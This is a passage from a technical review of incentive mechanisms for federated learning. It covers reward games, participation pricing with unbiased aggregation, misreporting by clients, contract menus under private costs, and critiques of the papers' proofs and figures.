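where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are its cost coefficients for computing and for privacy. The reward depends on the product $x_i\varepsilon_i$ because the noise in the update is inversely proportional to it. Clients cannot see the sum in the denominator, so they treat it as a known number $\phi$. Their best replies are then

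$$x_i^* = \sqrt{\frac{\tau}{2\phi a_i}}, \qquad \varepsilon_i^* = \sqrt{\frac{\tau}{2\phi b_i}}$$

A client that cares four times as much about privacy chooses a privacy budget half as large. Clients also have limits on computing and privacy loss over the whole training run, and the method enforces them by raising $a_i$ or $b_i$ for a client that is using up its allowance too quickly.

Without those limits, the replies cost the client $\tau/\phi$ and bring in $\log(x_i\varepsilon_i)\,\tau/\phi$. The client therefore profits only if $x_i\varepsilon_i$ exceeds $e$, about 2.72. Liu and Wang assume only that it is at least 1, which does not guarantee individual rationality. The logarithm also makes the shares depend on the unit of measurement. Two clients with products of 10 and 100 get one third and two thirds of the reward, but if the server counts data in units one tenth as large, they get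 40% and 60%.

Liu and Wang prove that at least one value of $\phi$ is consistent with the replies it produces, but they don't prove that there is only one. They also hold $\phi$ fixed when deriving the server's best reward, although a higher reward raises $\phi$. A server that fully anticipated its clients' replies would therefore choose a different reward.

Liu and Wang tested the method with 100 clients over 100 rounds on CIFAR-10. After 50 to 60 rounds the reward settled at about 76,300 per round, with clients using 40.1 units of data and a privacy budget of 20.7. If $\varepsilon$ has its usual meaning, this budget allows one record to change the probability of an output by a factor of about a billion, which is hardly any protection. Raising the server's total payments from 38 million to 399 million cut the model's loss by only 1.3%, from 0.001354 to 0.001337. To confirm the equilibrium,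 they compared their strategies with constant and random ones, which did worse, but this does not rule out other strategies that do better.

Xie, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *CoSIFL*, combine incentives with noise and a defence against malicious clients. They describe clients as weighing privacy, but the utility they write down does not include it:

$$u_i = \frac{w_i x_i}{\sum_j w_j x_j}\,\tau - s_i x_i$$

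Here $x_i$ is the number of examples the client uses in each training step, $s_i$ is the cost per example, and $w_i$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is higher if the client's data resemble everyone else's and if the client is good at flagging a corrupted model. This is the original game with a unit cost of $s_i/w_i$, so a client with a weight of one half competes as if its data cost twice as much.

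The privacy budget $\varepsilon_i$ appears only in the server's cost, where small budgets increase the model's loss. Xie and colleagues define a factor that rises with $\varepsilon_i$, supposedly to describe the effect on the client's utility. They may have meant to include this factor in the weight, since it reappears in their formula for the best reward. As the model is written, a client that cared even slightly about privacy would add as much noise as possible, since its pay would not change.

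Earlier work shows that, for a given set of clients and number of rounds, the clients' equilibrium is unique, the server's cost is convex in $\tau$, and the best reward solves a cubic equation. The server picks the clients by an approximate search. It starts with all candidates, repeatedly removes the slowest, finds the best number of rounds and reward for each remaining set, and keeps the combination with the lowest cost.

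With 100 candidates, the server's cost under CoSIFL was 3,509, against 20,310 to 28,333 under three other selection schemes. With ten candidates it was 35,000, against 50,000 to 67,668. At all five sizes tested, CoSIFL's cost is almost exactly 350,000 divided by the number of candidates, so these may be costs per candidate rather than totals. In a separate test, attackers tried to tell whether a given record had been in the training data. They scored above 0.74 without noise and close to 0.5 once the noise was strong enough, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

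### Overstated data and useless updates

All these designs pay for a quantity that the server cannot observe. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that contributions are hard to evaluate, but they derive their equilibrium by assuming that the server knows them exactly and that all data are equally good.

Suppose that in the first example A claims twice the data it really uses. Each claimed unit then costs A 0.5, so the clients play as if the unit costs were 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The threshold falls to 1.5, which equals C's unit cost, so C drops out. A and B each train on 1.56 units, but A claims 3.11. The server still pays 7 but gets 3.11 units of real data instead of 4. A's profit rises from 1.29 to 3.11, while B's falls to 0.78. Clients gain less from overclaiming under FEDBUD's logarithmic rule. At the equilibrium of the CIFAR-10 test, doubling its claim would raise a client's pay by only about 10%.

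A client can also free-ride by returning the model untrained. If A did this but still claimed 1.71 units, it would collect 3 for almost no work. Federated averaging would give its empty update 43% of the weight, so the model would move only 57% as far as it would with B's and C's updates alone. If claiming more takes no extra work, every client gains by raising its claim, so there is no equilibrium.

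Privacy budgets are equally easy to misreport, because clients add the noise themselves. In *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning*, Pagoti, Sinha and Sural (2025) give clients tokens for using less noise, and clients exchange the tokens for the latest shared model. They recognise that a client could claim a larger $\varepsilon$ than it used, but consider this unlikely because no money is involved and the extra noise would hurt the model. But their analysis assumes that one client's noise does not affect the model's value, so under that assumption a client could gain tokens by lying without losing anything.

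Xie and colleagues include a defence against bad updates. Each client keeps a small private test set and raises an alarm if the shared model performs clearly worse on it than the client's own previous model. The server compares the accuracy of the models held by clients that raised an alarm and those that didn't, then discards the updates from the group it doesn't trust. If it concludes that the shared model was corrupted, it restores the previous version. Repeat offenders face a ban, with some chance of returning.

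In one test with ten clients, one malicious client reversed the direction of its updates, and the server used no defence for ten rounds. After the server switched the defence on, accuracy recovered to around 90% by round 50. The method also did better than its rivals when 80% of clients were malicious, although its proof assumes fewer than half are. The proof does not show that the model converges to the best one, because its error bound includes a term from the starting error that does not shrink with more rounds.

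This defence targets updates that damage the model. The alarms would probably miss a client that returns the model unchanged, since it does no visible damage. Its pay would still depend on how much data it claims to use. The server could instead pay for measured improvement, as Shapley payments do, but it would then have to evaluate many combinations of clients. *Learning to Incentivize* (2025) discovers the quality of clients during training by combining a Stackelberg game with a multi-armed bandit, a method that tries options and gradually favours the best ones.

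## A price for each client's participation rate: Luo and colleagues' mechanism

Under a fixed reward, a client whose costs are too high stays out, and the model never learns from its data. That does little harm if the remaining clients hold similar data, but federated data are usually non-IID. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive Mechanism Design for Unbiased Federated Learning with Randomized Client Participation*, propose paying every client to take part some of the time. The server offers each client its own price, and the client chooses what fraction of the rounds to train in.

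### Removing the bias

Suppose two clients hold equal amounts of data and the model is a single number $w$. Client A's loss is $w^2$, which is lowest at 0, and client B's is $(w-10)^2$, which is lowest at 10. A model trained on both settles at 5. If the server pays only A to take part, the model settles at 0, however long it trains.

Random participation alone does not fix this. If A trains in 80% of rounds and B in 20%, and the server gives every update the same fixed weight, the model settles around 2. Wang and Ji (2023), in *A Lightweight Method for Tackling Unknown Participation Statistics in Federated Averaging*, prove more generally that if client $i$ takes part in each round with probability $q_i$ and its updates carry a constant weight $\omega_i$, training minimises an average of the clients' losses that weights client $i$ in proportion to $\omega_i q_i$. To give each client its proper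 share, the server must therefore set $\omega_i$ in proportion to $1/q_i$.

Luo and colleagues build this correction into the averaging step:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i \in S_t} \frac{a_i}{q_i}\left(w_{t+1}^i - w_t\right)$$

Here $w_t$ is the shared model at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ is the set of clients that take part, $w_{t+1}^i$ is client $i$'s version after local training, and $a_i$ is its share of all the clients' data. In the example, A's updates count 1.25 times their normal weight and B's count five times. Client $i$'s update has weight $a_i/q_i$ in a fraction $q_i$ of the rounds, so its average weight is $a_i$, and the expected result of a round is the same as if every client had taken part. The rule weights the changes to the model rather than the models themselves because the weights of the participating clients rarely add up to 1. If no client takes part, the model doesn't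 change.

This correction adds noise. A client's scaled contribution is either zero or $1/q_i$ times its normal size, so its variance is $(1-q_i)/q_i$ times the square of the normal size. The factor is 1 for a client that trains in half the rounds, 9 for one that trains in a tenth of them and 99 for one that trains in a hundredth. Noise slows training, so the server still benefits from high rates, particularly from clients that would otherwise rarely participate.

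### What a client wants

Each client chooses $q_i$ to maximise

$$U_i = P_i q_i - c_i q_i^2 + v_i\left(F(w_i^*) - \mathbb{E}[F(w_R)]\right)$$

where $P_i$ is the price per unit of participation, so that a client training in every round earns $P_i$ for the whole run. The coefficient $c_i$ sets its cost. $F$ is the global loss, the average of the clients' losses weighted by data; $w_R$ is the shared model after $R$ rounds; $w_i^*$ is the model the client would get by training alone; and $v_i$ is what the client would pay for one unit less of loss.

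Energy use should rise in proportion to the number of rounds a client joins, so the square in the cost must reflect something else. One possible reason is that a client first joins rounds when its device is idle, and then rounds when it has better uses for the device. Luo and colleagues include lost opportunities in the cost, but they chose the square mainly because it is easy to work with.

The last term is the intrinsic value, which Luo and colleagues believe they were the first to model in a federated incentive scheme. It compares the shared model with the client's own model, $w_i^*$, on everyone's data. Since $w_i^*$ is defined as the model with the lowest loss on the client's own training examples, the shared model cannot do better on those examples. The term therefore suits a client that expects to meet cases unlike its own, such as a hospital about to open a clinic in another region.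 Every client receives the final model whatever its participation rate, so the intrinsic value gives it a reason to improve the model, but it does not have to participate more to get access.

### A bound in place of the final loss

Neither side can calculate $\mathbb{E}[F(w_R)]$ when it makes its choice. To find out how a set of rates affects the final loss, the server would have to train the model at those rates, and it wants to set its prices before training. Zhan's group dealt with the same problem by fitting a curve to accuracy as a function of the amount of data. Luo and colleagues use a theorem about how fast training converges:

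$$\mathbb{E}[F(w_R)] - F^* \le \frac{1}{R}\left(\alpha\sum_i \frac{(1-q_i)\,a_i^2G_i^2}{q_i} + \beta\right)$$

Here $F^*$ is the lowest achievable loss, $G_i$ is an upper bound on the size of client $i$'s gradients, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ do not depend on the participation rates. The noise factor $(1-q_i)/q_i$ appears again, multiplied by a measure of how much client $i$'s updates matter. If every client trains in every round, the sum is zero and only $\beta/R$ remains.

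The theorem assumes that each client's loss is smooth, meaning its slope changes gradually, and strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola and has a single lowest point. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets these conditions, but neural networks do not. The theorem also assumes that gradients are bounded. Because the gradient of a strongly convex function grows without limit away from its lowest point, both assumptions can hold only if training stays within a limited region.

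The limits $G_i$ make the bound sensitive to non-IID data. If all clients drew their data from the same distribution, $G_i$ would be the same for all of them. The server can estimate each $G_i$ by asking clients to report the size of their gradients during training. Luo and colleagues call $a_iG_i$ data quality, but a client with many wrong labels may also have large gradients, and the server would then pay that client extra.

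The upper bound is also inaccurate at very low participation rates. As $q_i$ approaches zero, the bound goes to infinity, however little data client $i$ holds. In the example with A and B, leaving B out completely only raises the average loss from 25 to 50. This exaggeration matters little when the server is choosing among moderate rates, but it matters much more when the bound is also used to model how much a client wants to take part.

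### Solving the game backwards

Write $k_i = \alpha a_i^2G_i^2/R$ for client $i$'s weight in the bound. Once the bound replaces the expected loss, the part of the client's utility that depends on its own rate is

$$P_iq_i - c_iq_i^2 - \frac{v_ik_i}{q_i}$$

The other clients' rates appear only in their own terms of the sum. They affect how good the model will be, but not what client $i$ gains by changing its rate, so its best rate is the same whatever the others do. Clients sharing a fixed reward, by contrast, have to guess each other's contributions. The client raises its rate until

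$$P_i + \frac{v_ik_i}{q_i^2} = 2c_iq_i$$

or until it reaches its maximum. The left side is the gain from taking part slightly more often, and it falls or stays level as the rate rises, while the marginal cost on the right keeps rising. There is exactly one solution.

The terms separate because clients decide independently whether to participate in a given round, and the variances of independent quantities add. The drawback is that a bound with separate terms ignores whether one client's data could substitute for another's. If two hospitals see the same kinds of patient, one could largely stand in for the other, but the server will pay both as if their data were unique.

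Rearranging the client's condition gives the price that produces any desired rate, and multiplying it by the rate gives the total payment, $2c_iq_i^2 - v_ik_i/q_i$. The server chooses the rates that minimise $\sum_i k_i/q_i$ while keeping total payments within its budget $B$. Its objective puts no value on unspent money, so it spends everything unless all clients are already at their maximum. Let $\lambda$ be the multiplier on the budget, which measures how much one more unit of money would lower the bound. For every client below its maximum rate, the optimum satisfies

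$$\frac{1}{\lambda} = \frac{4c_iq_i^3}{k_i} + v_i$$

The left side is what the server pays, at the margin, to lower the bound by one unit. It must be the same for every client, because otherwise the server could do better by moving money from one client to another. This condition is equation 22 in Luo and colleagues' appendix. The theorem in their main text omits the factor $4R/\alpha$ from the first term, which gives wrong comparisons whenever clients differ in $v_i$.

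The server's problem is convex when written in terms of $x_i = 1/q_i$, the average number of rounds from one appearance of client $i$ to the next, because the bound is linear in $x_i$ and the payment, $2c_i/x_i^2 - v_ik_ix_i$, is convex in $x_i$. The condition above therefore identifies the true optimum, and the server only has to adjust $\lambda$ until the payments add up to $B$. Luo and colleagues treat the problem as non-convex, so they use an unnecessary step-by-step search over the total cost.

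### Clients that want only money

If no client has any intrinsic value, $c_iq_i^3/k_i$ is the same for all clients. The equilibrium rate is then proportional to $(k_i/c_i)^{1/3}$ and the price to $(c_ia_iG_i)^{2/3}$. If two clients have the same data but one has 8 times the cost of the other, the client with the higher cost takes part half as often at 4 times the price, so it receives twice as much money in total.

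With cost coefficients of 1 and 8 and a budget of 3.84, the first pair of prices below is best for the server. The second pair is best if the server must offer both clients the same price.

| Prices | Client | Cost coefficient | Price | Rate | Payment | Noise factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Cheap | 1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.25 |
| Individual | Costly | 8 | 6.4 | 0.4 | 2.56 | 1.5 |
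| Uniform | Cheap | 1 | 3.2 | 1 | 3.20 | 0 |
| Uniform | Costly | 8 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 4 |

Both schemes spend 3.84, but the noise factors add up to 1.75 with individual prices and to 4 with a uniform one. Individual pricing pays the most to the client that is worst value per round, because the noise falls steeply when a rare participant becomes less rare. Doubling the costly client's rate from 0.2 to 0.4 removes 2.5 from the total, whereas letting the cheap client skip a fifth of the rounds adds only 0.25.

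A client with more data participates more often and is offered a higher price, but both rise less than in proportion to its data. A client with twice as much data as another, and the same $c_i$ and $G_i$, participates 1.59 times as often and is offered 1.59 times the price. A server that set prices in proportion to data would offer that client twice the price and would ignore costs.

As in Sarikaya and Ercetin's game, each client keeps half its payment as profit, so a client that cares only about money never loses by taking part. But the high-cost client makes twice the profit of the low-cost one, 1.28 against 0.64, which gives a low-cost client an incentive to overstate its cost. Luo and colleagues assume that the server knows every client's cost and intrinsic value, and leave the case where it doesn't to future work.

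### Clients that pay the server

A client with a high intrinsic value would take part even without payment, and the server can take advantage of this. The price is zero when $2c_iq_i^3 = v_ik_i$, and the first term of the equilibrium condition is then $2v_i$. The condition becomes $1/\lambda = 3v_i$, so the threshold is

$$v_i = \frac{1}{3\lambda}$$

The server pays a client that values a unit of improvement at less than a third of what the server spends to obtain one. Above that threshold, the client pays the server. The threshold applies to clients below their maximum participation rate; a client that already trains in every round can start paying at a lower value.

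Suppose two clients both have $c_i = 1$ and $k_i = 1$, but the first wants only money and the second has $v_i = 1$. With a net budget of 0.54, $1/\lambda$ is about 2.05 and the threshold is about 0.68. The first client receives a price of 1.6 and trains in 80% of rounds. The second faces a price of −1.16 and trains in 64%, paying the server 0.74, which covers more than half of the 1.28 the server pays the first. The charge lowers the second client's participation from the 79% it would choose at a price of zero, but the extra money reduces the first client's noise factor by more than the second's increases. The two factors add up to 0.81, compared with 1.19 if the server could not charge anyone.

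This explains why, of two otherwise identical clients, the keener one takes part less often, a result Luo and colleagues describe as counter-intuitive. The result holds only for clients compared within one equilibrium. If everyone becomes keener, the server can pay each client less, so its budget buys more participation.

The mechanism's weak point is its treatment of clients that refuse to take part. As the server raises its charge, the client cuts its rate, but the total it pays, $v_ik_i/q_i - 2c_iq_i^2$, grows without limit. The client keeps paying because, under the bound, a model trained without it is infinitely bad. A real client could leave and lose only the difference between the shared model and its own. In the example, the second client spends 0.74 on charges and 0.41 on training, so it gains only if the shared model is worth at least 1.15 more to it than the one it could train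 alone. Luo and colleagues do not impose individual rationality, and their conditions do not guarantee it for clients that pay. Some of these clients might prefer to pay without training, which *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* (2026) allows.

### The test on 40 Raspberry Pis

Luo and colleagues ran the mechanism on 40 Raspberry Pis (small, cheap computers) connected over Wi-Fi to a laptop acting as the server. They used three datasets: 22,377 artificial examples, 14,463 MNIST digits, and 35,155 handwritten lower-case letters from EMNIST. All three were non-IID, and some devices had far more examples than others. With MNIST, a device might hold anywhere from one to six of the ten different digits. The model was logistic regression, which satisfies the convexity assumption but was very small by 2023 standards. Costs and intrinsic values varied at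 random between devices, and each result is an average over 20 runs.

Luo and colleagues compared their prices with a uniform price and with prices proportional to each client's data, all under the same budget, and measured how long each took to reach a target loss or accuracy.

| Data | Target | Individual prices | Data-weighted prices | Uniform price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Loss | 711 s | 791 s | 903 s |
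| Artificial | Accuracy | 668 s | 759 s | 871 s |
| MNIST | Loss | 926 s | 1,384 s | 1,969 s |
| MNIST | Accuracy | 411 s | 1,096 s | 1,767 s |
| EMNIST | Loss | 1,448 s | 1,758 s | 2,735 s |
| EMNIST | Accuracy | 1,412 s | 1,766 s | 2,645 s |

Training was fastest with individual prices in all six comparisons. Compared with a uniform price, individual prices reduced the time by between 21% (on the artificial data) and 77% (for accuracy on MNIST). Luo and colleagues claim a 69% saving on MNIST in their introduction, but the MNIST times give savings of 77% (411 seconds against 1,767) and 53% (926 against 1,969). They also mention 69% as a target accuracy, which may be where the number came from. They also swap the MNIST and EMNIST percentages in their discussion of the results, so it is safer to rely on the times.

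These times show that a server can use the bound to rank sets of rates sensibly, at least for a convex model, even though the bound counts rounds and the test measured seconds. They do not show that clients would respond to the prices as predicted, because Luo and colleagues calculated the rate each client would choose under each pricing scheme and trained at those rates, rather than letting devices choose. The comparison also leaves out schemes that pay a fixed subset of clients, which Luo and colleagues set out to improve on, so the test does not measure the benefit of removing the bias.

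The clients' total utility on MNIST was also 77,975 higher than under uniform pricing. Almost all of that gain is the intrinsic value of a better model, which Luo and colleagues had set at an average of 30,000 per unit of loss. Payments and costs account for little of it, because the MNIST budget was 40 under every scheme and the 40 clients' total costs could not have been much more than about 800, even if all of them had trained in every round.

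On the artificial data, raising the average intrinsic value from 0 to 4,000 and then to 80,000 raised the number of clients that paid the server from none to three and then to five. The twentyfold second increase added only two payers because the threshold for paying also rose. The equilibrium condition requires $1/\lambda$ to exceed every client's $v_i$, so a client pays only if its intrinsic value is high relative to the others'.

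### Unknown rates and missing clients

The server has to know $q_i$ to divide an update by it. In the game it can calculate $q_i$ from the client's cost and intrinsic value, but an error in either leaves some of the bias in place. If the server expects a client to participate in half the rounds and it participates in 40%, that client counts for only 80% of its proper share. Morishita (2026), in *Who Trains Matters*, shows that such errors add a term to the loss bound that does not shrink with more training. The term grows with the square of the error and with the differences between clients' gradients.

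The server can see when a client participates, though not how much data the client has used, so it can correct its estimates. Wang and Ji's FedAU algorithm does this without any prior knowledge of the participation rates. Each client keeps a running average of the intervals between its appearances and uses that average as its weight. An interval counts as finished when it reaches a cut-off, typically 50 rounds, so that one long absence does not produce an enormous weight.

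FedAU's guarantee does not need convexity, and Wang and Ji tested the method on convolutional neural networks with 250 simulated clients. On CIFAR-10, with clients participating independently at random, FedAU reached 77.3% test accuracy, compared with 74.1% for averaging the updates that arrived and 77.0% for dividing updates by the true participation probabilities. FedAU could beat the true probabilities because it uses how often each client actually participated. A client with a 2% chance per round will participate about 200 times in 10,000 rounds, but 170 or 230 would not be unusual.

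FedAU involves no prices, but a server that posts prices could use it in place of calculated rates. It would not help much with phones that contribute only once, since a rate can hardly be estimated from one appearance. Wang and Ji suggest pooling the records of similar devices in the same area.

Morishita distinguishes taking part in a round from enrolling, which may depend on the type of device, its software or the owner's consent. Even if the server corrects perfectly for uneven participation among enrolled clients, the model will still be fitted to the kind of client that enrols. Dividing by the probability of enrolling as well would correct this, but it requires information about people who never joined. If the server knows only totals, such as the share of users in each region, it can adjust the weights of enrolled clients to match them, which corrects part of the bias.

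### Accepting some bias

Under Luo and colleagues' bound, the server must pay every client, because leaving out even one makes the bound infinite. Xu, Zhang and Huang (2026) drop this requirement in *JSAM*. In their design, clients bear only a privacy cost and have no interest in the model. The server does not know how much each client minds losing privacy, so it asks them and sets the payments so that a client does best on average by answering truthfully. It also chooses how often to select each client. Xu and colleagues use a different bound, which requires smooth losses and bounded gradients but not convexity. It includes a finite penalty for the total difference between the selection probabilities and equal shares.

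With a finite penalty, the server can weigh bias against payments, and it pays the most privacy-sensitive clients nothing and never selects them. The least sensitive client gets at least an equal share of the rounds, and those in between get exactly an equal share, except for one client at the boundary that may get less. In simulations with 100 clients on non-IID versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, test accuracy was up to 15% better than under mechanisms that require unbiased selection. One reason is that a client that tolerates very little privacy leakage adds so much noise that including it can hurt the model more than leaving it out.

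Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation*, use no payments and measure the model's value to each client on that client's own held-out data. This avoids the odd feature of the 2023 utility, in which clients care about everyone's data equally. A client takes part only if the shared model beats its own. It estimates how its accuracy would vary with the weight the server gives its updates, and reports that curve along with the minimum it will accept. The server then looks for weights that keep as many clients as possible above their minimum. Because the server chooses the weights to retain clients, the model no longer minimises the original average loss. The method also relies on clients reporting honestly and ignores the cost of computing.

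### Choices that depend on each other

Once clients' choices interact, the server can no longer solve for each client separately. In *Tackling System-Induced Bias in Federated Learning*, Wang, Luo and Tang (2024) studied clients whose availability changes over time, for example because people charge their phones at night. In a later version, *An Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning With Time-Varying Client Availability* (2026), they prove that the clients' choices under any prices form a potential game. In such a game, a single function tracks every player's gain from changing its own choice, much as the total of pairwise gains does in a symmetric hedonic game. The server can therefore find an equilibrium by optimising that function. Using real records of client availability, they report convergence up to 2.49 times as fast as under other schemes.

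Clients also affect one another when each wants training to finish quickly. *Energy Minimization for Participatory Federated Learning in IoT Analyzed via Game Theory* (2025) models 50 identical devices, each of which chooses its probability of taking part. Each device weighs its energy use against the number of rounds until the model converges, and receives a reward for taking part. Because the devices are identical, they all settle on the same probability, and the paper uses the price of anarchy to measure how far this outcome falls short of the best coordinated choice.

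Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian (2026), in *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation*, also use neither a leader nor payments. Clients adjust how much data they use during training. If the game is strongly monotone, which gives it a single Nash equilibrium, the amounts converge to that equilibrium and the model converges too, with guarantees for both convex and non-convex losses. Maleki and colleagues don't need a convergence bound as a proxy for model quality, because they directly assume how each client's payoff depends on everyone's data. The final model weights clients by the data they choose to contribute, so a client that contributes less has less influence, and the bias that Luo and colleagues set out to remove remains.

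The strong assumptions also remain in payment schemes. Pang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents*, pay clients to collect data that bring their mix of labels closer to a reference mix. Their Stackelberg game also uses a convergence bound in place of model quality, and that bound still assumes strongly convex losses and bounded gradients. However, it uses the distance between the two mixes of labels, which can be measured, where the 2023 bound uses an estimated limit on gradients. To check the clients' work, the server scores each client's model against another client's, without seeing anyone's data.

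## When the server does not know clients' costs

Luo and colleagues assume that the server knows each client's cost and sets that client's price accordingly. When clients care only about money, the price is proportional to the cost coefficient raised to the power 2/3, so clients with higher costs get higher prices. In practice, the server would have to learn these costs, most obviously by asking the clients, who gain by exaggerating them.

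### What a client gains by exaggerating

Suppose one small client among many reports twice its true cost. Its report hardly changes how the server divides the rest of the budget, but its own price rises by about 59% (a factor of $2^{2/3}$). The client then chooses the participation rate that suits its true cost. That rate is proportional to the price, so it also rises by 59% unless it reaches the client's maximum. The client's profit is proportional to the square of the price, so it becomes about 2.5 times as large.

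The server believes the report and expects the client to take part 21% less often than before, but the client takes part exactly twice as often as predicted. The server can easily detect this. If it predicted a rate of 20%, it would expect the client to take part in about 20 of 100 rounds, with a standard deviation of 4, and would see about 40. The mismatch also damages the model, because this client's updates get double their proper weight.

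But a careful client can avoid detection by training only as often as the server predicts. The table below gives prices and rates relative to an honest client's, and money in units of an honest client's profit.

| Behaviour | Price | Rate | Payment | Real cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Doubles its reported cost, then trains as it likes | 1.59 | 1.59 | 5.04 | 2.52 | 2.52 |
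| Doubles its reported cost, then trains as predicted | 1.59 | 0.79 | 2.52 | 0.63 | 1.89 |

The client in the last row behaves the same as an honest client with twice the cost, so the server cannot detect the lie from participation records. Bigger lies are even more profitable. For example, a small client that reports eight times its cost and trains as predicted takes part half as often but makes 3.75 times the honest profit. The server could try to audit the costs, but they include lost opportunities, which only the client can judge.

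If every client doubles its reported cost, the server can raise prices by only 41%, because its budget must cover clients that appear more costly. If clients then choose how often to train, they take part 41% more often and the server owes twice its budget. If they train only as often as the server predicted from the reported costs, it stays within budget but gets 29% less participation.

### Menus of contracts

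The server can let clients choose from a menu of contracts instead of asking for their costs. Each contract states an amount of work and a payment. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya call contract theory the most common approach when a server acts as an employer and clients as employees.

The menu must satisfy incentive compatibility as well as individual rationality, meaning that each client does at least as well with the contract meant for its type as with any other. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Paid with Models*, invoke the revelation principle, a general theorem that implies the server loses nothing by offering just one contract per type.

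Suppose effort $q$ is worth $4q$ to the server and costs a client either $q^2$ or $2q^2$, with equal probability. If the server knows which cost a client has, it asks a low-cost client for 2 units and pays 4, and it asks a high-cost client for 1 unit and pays 2. Each payment just covers the client's cost. The server earns 4 from a low-cost client and 2 from a high-cost client, for an average of 3.

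If the server can't tell the types apart, this menu fails, because the low-cost client can take the other contract, do 1 unit for 2 and keep a profit of 1. Every client then does 1 unit, and the server earns 2. It has two ways to improve on that:

| Menu | Low-cost client: effort, payment, profit | High-cost client: effort, payment, profit | Server's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known costs | 2, 4, 0 | 1, 2, 0 | 3 |
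| Private costs, higher pay for the low-cost type | 2, 5, 1 | 1, 2, 0 | 2.5 |
| Private costs, best menu | 2, 4.44, 0.44 | 0.67, 0.89, 0 | 2.67 |

In the second row, the server pays the low-cost client an extra 1 to make the larger contract as attractive as the smaller one. In the third, it also makes the smaller contract less attractive. If the smaller contract asks for $q_H$ units and pays $2q_H^2$, a low-cost client could take it and keep a profit of $q_H^2$, so the server has to leave that client at least this much, which economists call an information rent. Cutting $q_H$ from 1 to 2/3 loses the server 0.22 on each high-cost client but saves 0.56 on each low-cost one.

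Private information therefore reduces the server's payoff by 0.33 on average. Two thirds of that goes to low-cost clients as profit, and the rest is welfare lost because high-cost clients do too little work. The menu still earns the server far more than a single price per unit, which would earn it at most 1.5. But to design the menu, the server has to know the two possible costs and how common each is. For example, if nine in ten clients had low costs, it would ask the high-cost clients for only 0.18 units.

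### Private costs and private delays

*Incentive Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Multi-Dimensional Private Information* (Ding, Fang and Huang, 2020) applies menus to client types that differ in their cost $\theta$ per training example and their communication time $t$. Each client knows its own $\theta$ and $t$. The server announces a deadline $t_{\max}$ for every round and a menu of contracts, each of which pays $r$ for training on $s$ examples per round. A client earns $r - \theta s$ if it meets the deadline but is not paid for its work if it misses, so slow clients do not take part.

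The server minimises a weighted sum of the model's error, for which it uses a convergence bound, and its payments. Training lasts for a fixed total time $T$, so a longer deadline admits more clients but leaves time for fewer rounds. If the server hires only clients of one type and sets the deadline to suit them, its lowest possible cost is

$$G(\theta, t) = \frac{\gamma_1 t}{T} + 1.89\,\gamma_1^{2/3}\gamma_2^{1/3}\theta^{1/3}$$

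where $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are the weights on error and on money. This turns two private characteristics into one ranking. The cube root means that a client with eight times the data cost of another has only twice as large a second term.

With full information, the server hires only the type with the lowest $G$ and pays it exactly its cost. It has no reason to hire a second type because costs are proportional to the amount of data and no client runs out of data. In the two-type example above, by contrast, each client's marginal cost rose as it did more work, so it was best for the server to get some work from every client.

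Ding and colleagues then suppose that the server knows how many clients of each type there are, but not each client's type. The server does no worse than if it knew, because it can offer the same single contract and no other type can profit from it. A client with a higher data cost would lose money. A client with a lower data cost can't meet the deadline, because its delay must be longer. Otherwise it would have had a lower $G$ and been the preferred type.

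If the server knows only the probability of each type, it may offer a contract that no client can take. With five equally likely types, the preferred type is missing 51% of the time among three clients and 0.4% of the time among 25. Ding and colleagues couldn't find a formula for the best menu, so they propose a simpler menu that offers a single contract to a chosen group of types and nothing to the rest. The payment has to cover the highest cost in the group, so members with lower costs make a profit. The server's extra cost has a proven upper limit and approaches zero as the number of clients grows.

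The server may skip a type and still choose lower-ranked ones. In a simulation with three clients, it picked all of the five types except the third. The third type was the fastest, but its data cost was twice that of the next most expensive type, and including it would have raised everyone's pay.

Ding and colleagues report that their contracts cut the server's cost by up to 73.72% compared with a uniform contract. This figure follows from the formula for $G$. With the constants they chose, $G$ is proportional to $\theta^{1/3} + t$, which is 4.1 for the best type. The uniform contract uses the highest data cost and the longest delay of any type, which gives 15.6, and 4.1 is 73.72% less. A more carefully designed uniform contract would have done better. When they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 500 clients, their contracts saved up to 45.69% over the uniform contract with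 10 local updates per round and up to 37.37% with 50.

The analysis assumes that every client's data come from the same distribution. With non-IID data, hiring a single type could produce the biased model that Luo and colleagues set out to avoid. The contracts also assume that the server knows how many examples each client uses, because that number sets the client's weight in the average. Menus remove the reason to lie about costs, but a client can still claim more data than it used.

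Later designs vary what clients must contribute or how they are rewarded. *Carpe Diem* (2025) rewards clients for being available early in training as well as for effort, and again leaves them with zero utility if the server knows their types. *Paid with Models* replaces money with versions of the trained model that differ in accuracy. A copy of a model costs almost nothing, so if the coordinator knows everyone's costs, it gives the best model to all and asks each party for as much data as it can without pushing the party's profit below what it could make by training alone. This is a more realistic outside option than zero. If costs are private, the same contract would again tempt efficient parties to pose as inefficient ones, so the coordinator may have to give worse models to parties that contribute less. It can't promise exact accuracies in advance, because the quality of the shared model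 depends on which types sign up.

### DaringFed: both sides lack information

Clients may also lack information that the server has. *DaringFed* (Xin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies online federated learning, where clients arrive one at a time and the server merges each update immediately. A client's cost depends on its computing resources $\theta$, which only the client knows, and on the bandwidth $\tau$ that the server will give it, which only the server knows. More of either lowers the cost. The client does not value the model itself, so it joins if the reward $\gamma$ covers its expected cost.

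The server can influence that expectation through Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. The server commits in advance to a rule for which signal it sends at each level of bandwidth. The client knows the rule and updates its beliefs accordingly, so its beliefs are correct on average.

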